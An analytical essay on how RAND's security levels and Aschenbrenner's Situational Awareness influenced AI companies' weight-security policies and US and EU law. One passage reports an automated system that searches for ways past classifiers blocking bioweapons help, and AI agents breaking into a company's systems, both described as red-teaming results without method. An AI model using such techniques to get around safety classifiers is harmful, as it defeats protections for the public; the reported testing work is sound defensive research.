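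Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those in AI. Its program of general security improvements has a target date of July 2027. The SL5 Task Force's target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, and its paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says automated AI research will likely come first on the default path. If these dates are right, the weights Aschenbrenner most fears losing, those of an automated AI researcher, could exist for a year or more before anyone can protect them at SL5.

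The leading companies seem to be at least one level below SL4. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

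The two people are anonymous, but Rosen spoke on the record, and Anthropic has conceded much of the point. According to Mehta, the company's August 2026 Risk Report acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so that weakness alone may mean Anthropic doesn't fully meet SL3.

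### Whether RAND's attacker grades still hold

RAND graded attackers in 2024 partly by their money and staff, but AI may be making both less reliable measures of what an attacker can do. Nevo warned in 2025 that AI models would increasingly strengthen adversaries with fewer resources. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that searches for ways past the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human submission to the company's bug bounties in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

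Getting past a classifier differs from breaking into a network. The startup Cathedral's AI agents broke into Anthropic's business systems, which is closer to what RAND graded, but security professionals ran those agents, and Anthropic says the intrusion exposed no weights. Neither case shows that an amateur with $1,000 can now do the work of a criminal gang.

If AI does give small groups such hacking skills, the scores for digital attacks by OC1 to OC3 would need revising first, even though RAND's experts agreed most about those. The scores for bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers should change less, since a hacking model does not give an amateur a spy network or legal cover.

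Companies can also use AI to find security flaws in their own systems, which could lower the cost of some of RAND's more expensive measures, such as the search for zero-days at SL5. Mehta writes that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break certain encryption standards. RAND relies on encrypted weights from SL1 upward, so its encryption measures may need to be reassessed if those standards include the ones that protect the weights.

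### Slower research and the incentive to race

A common objection to strict security is that it would slow American research too much. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner replies that the country is better off advancing at 90 percent speed and keeping its lead than advancing at full speed and having everything stolen. He accepts that a laboratory adopting strict security alone could lose out commercially, so he wants all of them to bear the same burden. He also thinks the government will eventually impose strict security, and that a sudden crackdown would be far more disruptive than gradual preparation.

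His comparison assumes that everything leaks without better security and nothing leaks with it. A simple model shows how much depends on this assumption. In the model, American laboratories progress at speed 1, Chinese laboratories progress at speed *c* through their own work, and a share *L* of the growing American lead leaks. Without better security, the lead grows at a rate of (1 − *c*)(1 − *L*). With perfect security and a slowdown of *s*, it grows at 1 − *s* − *c*. Security therefore makes the lead grow faster if *L* is greater than *s* / (1 − *c*).

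If China progresses at half the American speed, a 10 percent slowdown is worthwhile only if more than 20 percent of the lead would otherwise leak, and a 30 percent slowdown only if more than 60 percent would. If China progresses at 80 percent of the American speed, even a 10 percent slowdown is worthwhile only if more than half the lead would otherwise leak. Imperfect security raises all of these thresholds. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strong if the slowdown is small and Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American secrets, but it weakens quickly as those laboratories get better at making their own discoveries.

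Nobody has published a good estimate of the slowdown, and Aschenbrenner's 10 percent is only an illustration. The slowdown could be larger. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, break its SL3 rules because they give full access to the weights. Popular machine learning platforms would probably fail the software review at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the enclaves. But researchers who don't need direct access to the weights could work outside the enclaves with fewer restrictions.

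Better security could also give countries more reason to race. Being first is worth more to a country if rivals can't quickly copy its breakthroughs, and a rival that can no longer steal may build faster or turn to sabotage. Aschenbrenner expects the opposite. He argues that a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race with no room for safety, while a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, for example by spending an extra six months on alignment research. That works only if the leader slows down when it is ahead. American companies also compete with each other, so even a secure lead over China would not give any one of them much reason to wait.

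## How the proposals reached companies and governments

Later texts vary in how closely they are connected to RAND's report or Aschenbrenner's proposals. Some use the terms of one of the two documents, for instance by setting a goal at SL4. Some cite a document without adopting its terms. Others recommend something similar but don't indicate where the idea came from. Similarity alone is poor evidence of influence, because researchers at AI companies were complaining about weak security well before June 2024.

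The texts also differ in legal force. Only laws and contracts create duties that others can enforce. Recommendations are not binding, and a company can rewrite its own voluntary commitments.

### Google DeepMind's levels

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, refers to the 2023 interim version of RAND's study, whose final report came out 13 days later. The framework has five security levels of its own and gives a rough RAND equivalent for all but the lowest.

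| DeepMind's level in 2024 | Main protection | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models | Level 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | With some exceptions, nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone | Levels 3 to 4 |
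| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers reach models only through hardened, closely logged workstations | Level 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot access the weights at all; confidential computing | Level 5 |

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner put protection against well-resourced terrorists and criminals at about level 1.5 on this scale, and protection against states like North Korea at level 3. Google DeepMind labeled level 0 "Status quo" and described it as industry-standard practice, which could mean Google's own security or the industry's in general. Aschenbrenner was not quite right to call this an admission that the company was at level 0. It is a plausible inference, since a company already at level 1 would have had good reason to mention it.

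Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, matches security levels to capabilities, which the 2024 framework did not, and uses RAND's numbering. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. For models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Earlier versions recommended only SL2 for such misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the research organization GovAI.

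Google DeepMind also uses RAND's attacker grades in its reasoning. It expects a model that helps build biological or chemical weapons to be most useful to groups with low to medium resources, and thinks those groups probably couldn't carry out an OC3 theft. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks. But it expects automated defenses to limit the damage from a theft, and concludes that stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

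Google DeepMind does not recommend SL5 for any capability. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends SL4 and says the whole field must adopt that level. Aschenbrenner fears losing such a model most, and he would protect it at roughly SL5. By RAND's figures, SL4 is meant to stop an attacker with $10 million, and SL5 an attacker with $1 billion.

Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not their lists of measures, so a model at Google's SL3 may lack some protections that RAND lists for SL3. The new 2+ level makes comparison even harder because it includes background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams, which RAND places at SL3.

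The company can also accept less than the recommended level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because that security matches how other developers protect similar models. If every developer applied that test, they could all stay at the same low level.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under that promise, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required at least the "ASL-4" security standard for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. The standard was meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights, and Anthropic expected that such a model might need even stronger security.

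Anthropic never worked out ASL-4 in detail. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy cites RAND's study among the guidance the company would follow "where appropriate" for the lower ASL-3 standard, but does not use RAND's levels. Despite the similar numbers, ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, while ASL-3 did not cover threats from insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

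The promise also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of the dangerous capability levels without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry but does not include reaching SL4 in Anthropic's own plans. The recommendation applies to models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and to models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic's own plans for models that could automate research include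 ambitious security research and a comprehensive log of AI development, which AI would search for signs of threats.

Anthropic had earlier cited RAND, but it began using RAND's levels in the same revision that ended its own commitment to state-level security. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, treat the old ASL-4 security standard as equivalent to SL4, although the old policy did not define it that way. They note that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place. However, the company used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if competitors did less, and it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

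Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. As an example, Anthropic quoted RAND's statement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

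The RAND quotation is about SL5, but Anthropic's new recommendation is for SL4, so the quotation does not show that a company would need help to reach the recommended level. It is more relevant to the old policy, which left open whether a model that sped up AI research would need more than ASL-4.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that the policy could easily have seemed more binding. Williams and Freund came to accept most of Anthropic's reasoning but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks in return.

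Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps SL4 as a recommendation for the industry and redefines the automation threshold. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress becomes twice as fast, automated research is the probable cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9<sup>2</sup>).

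Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case it will wait until it matches them. Anthropic could therefore return to roughly SL4 under its own rules, but this depends on what it can learn about its competitors.

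Anthropic also wants security to match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to protect their weights from each other, so an agreement that included Chinese developers could, in principle, reduce the security Anthropic considers necessary. Aschenbrenner's plan has no comparable provision because he assumes China will keep trying to steal.

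### Other companies and the wider use of RAND's levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. Both events came before RAND's final report and Aschenbrenner's essay, so neither text can explain why the policies exist.

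OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ties security to the company's own capability grades, "High" and "Critical", rather than to RAND's levels, which Google DeepMind uses. Like RAND's approach, it calls for stronger security as models become more capable, but an outsider cannot directly translate a High safeguard into an SL number.

People now also use RAND's levels to discuss security outside the companies' policies. The SL5 Task Force, which works with more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, national security and industry, is named after the highest level. The people who told the Financial Times about security at OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their assessments in RAND's terms.

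### Political endorsements and the Gladstone report

Aschenbrenner's essay quickly reached a political audience. In September 2024, Ivanka Trump recommended it on X and repeated its forecast of AGI by 2027. She held no public office, but her father was running for president. Her post shows that the essay had readers close to the next administration, but not that it changed any policy.

Two months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" program for AGI the leading recommendation of its annual report. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority access to supplies under defense procurement rules. The recommendation resembles the government AGI project that Aschenbrenner expected, but it does not mention him. He wanted laboratories secured so that the country would not lose the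 race to AGI. The commission also wanted the country to win that race, but it did not recommend that laboratories vet staff or isolate data centers.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote the most direct successor to the essay, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They call the essay an "influential manifesto," link to Ivanka Trump's post, and recount Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI and his prediction that Washington would eventually consider nationalizing superintelligence research. Over twelve months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data center builders, and inspected data centers with former special forces operators.

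They conclude that all leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures them. The claim of penetration is stronger than Aschenbrenner's forecast of leaks. It relies heavily on unnamed sources, and much of the report is redacted, so outsiders cannot check how many of those sources had direct knowledge of a theft.

Harris and Harris also give more attention to hardware and sabotage than Aschenbrenner does. Data centers depend on Chinese components that could contain hidden means of spying or disruption, and moving production to the United States would take years. They therefore want to build a new data center with security designed in from the start, and to combine the project with operations that disrupt similar efforts by adversaries. They take seriously a scenario in which China copies a laboratory's work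 just before the laboratory reaches superintelligence, then quietly sabotages the laboratory and finishes the work itself. To protect against this, the laboratory would have to notice subtle damage to its own research as well as guard the weights.

One former OpenAI researcher said that the company understood the danger but had little reason to act. He guessed that its leaders expected only mild punishment for poor security, while a slowdown could make them lose the race. He had no direct knowledge of their thinking, but his explanation fits Aschenbrenner's argument that no company can adopt strict security alone without falling behind.

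Harris and Harris had been investigating laboratory security since 2022, so their concern did not come from Aschenbrenner. Their March 2024 report, published three months before his essay, included warnings from people inside the laboratories. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab because it was so thoroughly spied on. The essay gave Harris and Harris a well-known text to cite and may have widened their audience.

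### Laws and official plans

The American government has so far concentrated on its own systems and suppliers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends technical standards for high-security data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. This is close to the goal of SL5, but these centers are meant for military and intelligence work, not for frontier AI labs. The plan also recommends that the government and private developers work together against hackers and insider threats. Its recommendations are directed at federal agencies and impose no duties on companies.

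The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2025, comes closer to Aschenbrenner's proposals. It would have the NSA write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The playbook would also cover how the government might build such AI itself in a highly secure environment, including how to vet staff and protect weights. The bill would not require laboratories to follow the playbook.

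Congress went further with military suppliers in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which directs the Pentagon to set physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI contractors and write them into its contracts. A company can avoid these requirements by not selling to the Pentagon. Like the Action Plan and the House bill, the act has aims similar to those of Aschenbrenner's and RAND's proposals, but this is no evidence that either inspired it.

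The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from March 2025, set RAND's SL3 goal or an equivalent as the minimum security for the riskiest models. The final code of July 2025 dropped RAND's levels. Each company instead defines which attackers its security should stop, including outside groups and insiders, which resembles RAND's method of starting from the attacker.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on, without setting a RAND level. California's SB 53 doesn't set one either. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and largely lets them decide how strong that protection should be.

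### A shared measure and a call for urgency

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies both name RAND's security levels, while the texts that cite Aschenbrenner's essay are mostly about national competition and a larger role for the state. The company policies partly support the conclusion that RAND provided the scale for measuring security, while Aschenbrenner made the problem seem urgent.

RAND's and Aschenbrenner's roles overlapped. RAND also called for immediate investment and said that SL5 would probably need government help. Anthropic used RAND's argument about the national security community to explain why it could not promise the strictest security alone. Nevo later proposed a national sprint toward SL5, making a more detailed case for a state role than Aschenbrenner's essay does. Aschenbrenner, in turn, graded Google DeepMind on a scale based on RAND's, which introduced that scale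 to readers who might never have read a technical study.

RAND's levels are popular but only partly a shared measure. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both name SL4 as the goal for models that automate AI research, but neither promises to reach it regardless of what others do, and Google DeepMind explicitly leaves out RAND's list of measures. Two companies could both announce that they had reached SL4 with quite different defenses, and an outsider would need an independent test to find out which of them could stop an attack by a state.
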